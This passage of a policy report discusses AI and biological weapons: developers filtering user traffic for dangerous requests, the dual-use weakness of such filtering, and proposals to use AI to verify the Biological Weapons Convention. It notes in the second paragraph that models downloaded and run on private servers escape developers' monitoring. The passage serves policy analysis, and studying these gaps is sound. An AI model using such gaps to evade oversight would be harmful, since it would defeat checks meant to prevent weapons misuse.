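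Companies that run AI models for customers can see much more, because users' questions and the models' answers pass through their computers. Most developers of the most advanced language models already filter this traffic for dangerous requests. This filtering is the closest modern equivalent of a safeguard plan's program inspections. It has the same weakness, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons designer may ask very similar questions, just as engineers can use the same airflow program to design aircraft or missiles.

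This monitoring also covers few specialised biological tools. Only 3.8 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey could be used only through the developer's computers. A user who downloads a model and runs it on a private server escapes monitoring, as India's weapons designers did when they built their own machines.

### AI verification of the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC bans the development of biological weapons, so a state that uses AI to design one already violates the treaty. But the treaty provides no way to detect the violation. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

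The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades, so even a vague offer was a notable change. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed it. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* noted in January 2026 that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and that neither the White House nor the State Department had published a plan.

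The IAEA's work on Iran suggests one possible use for AI. In 2015 the agency found passages in published Iranian papers that matched intelligence about weapons modelling. An AI system could compare far more papers, patents and government declarations than human analysts could. This would probably produce leads rather than proof, and investigators would still need the right to ask questions and visit laboratories, which the BWC doesn't provide.

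Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been discussing compliance and verification in a working group they set up in December 2022. They were still looking for ways to strengthen the treaty in September 2026, when NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) said that it faced "a defining test". Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes meetings held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on how science and technology could help, from scientific advice to practical tools. In November, Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures should cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks.

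Fluegel advised the BWC's members to spend less time analysing the details of Trump's proposal and more time using the political opening it had created. James Lewis, who also criticised the chip controls, is much less hopeful. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he calls the idea of an international agreement on using AI to create biological weapons "disconnected from reality". American support would remove one of the obstacles that ended the inspection talks in 2001. But a workable system would also need access to laboratories and computers, including American ones, and Trump's announcement did not say what the United States would let anyone examine.
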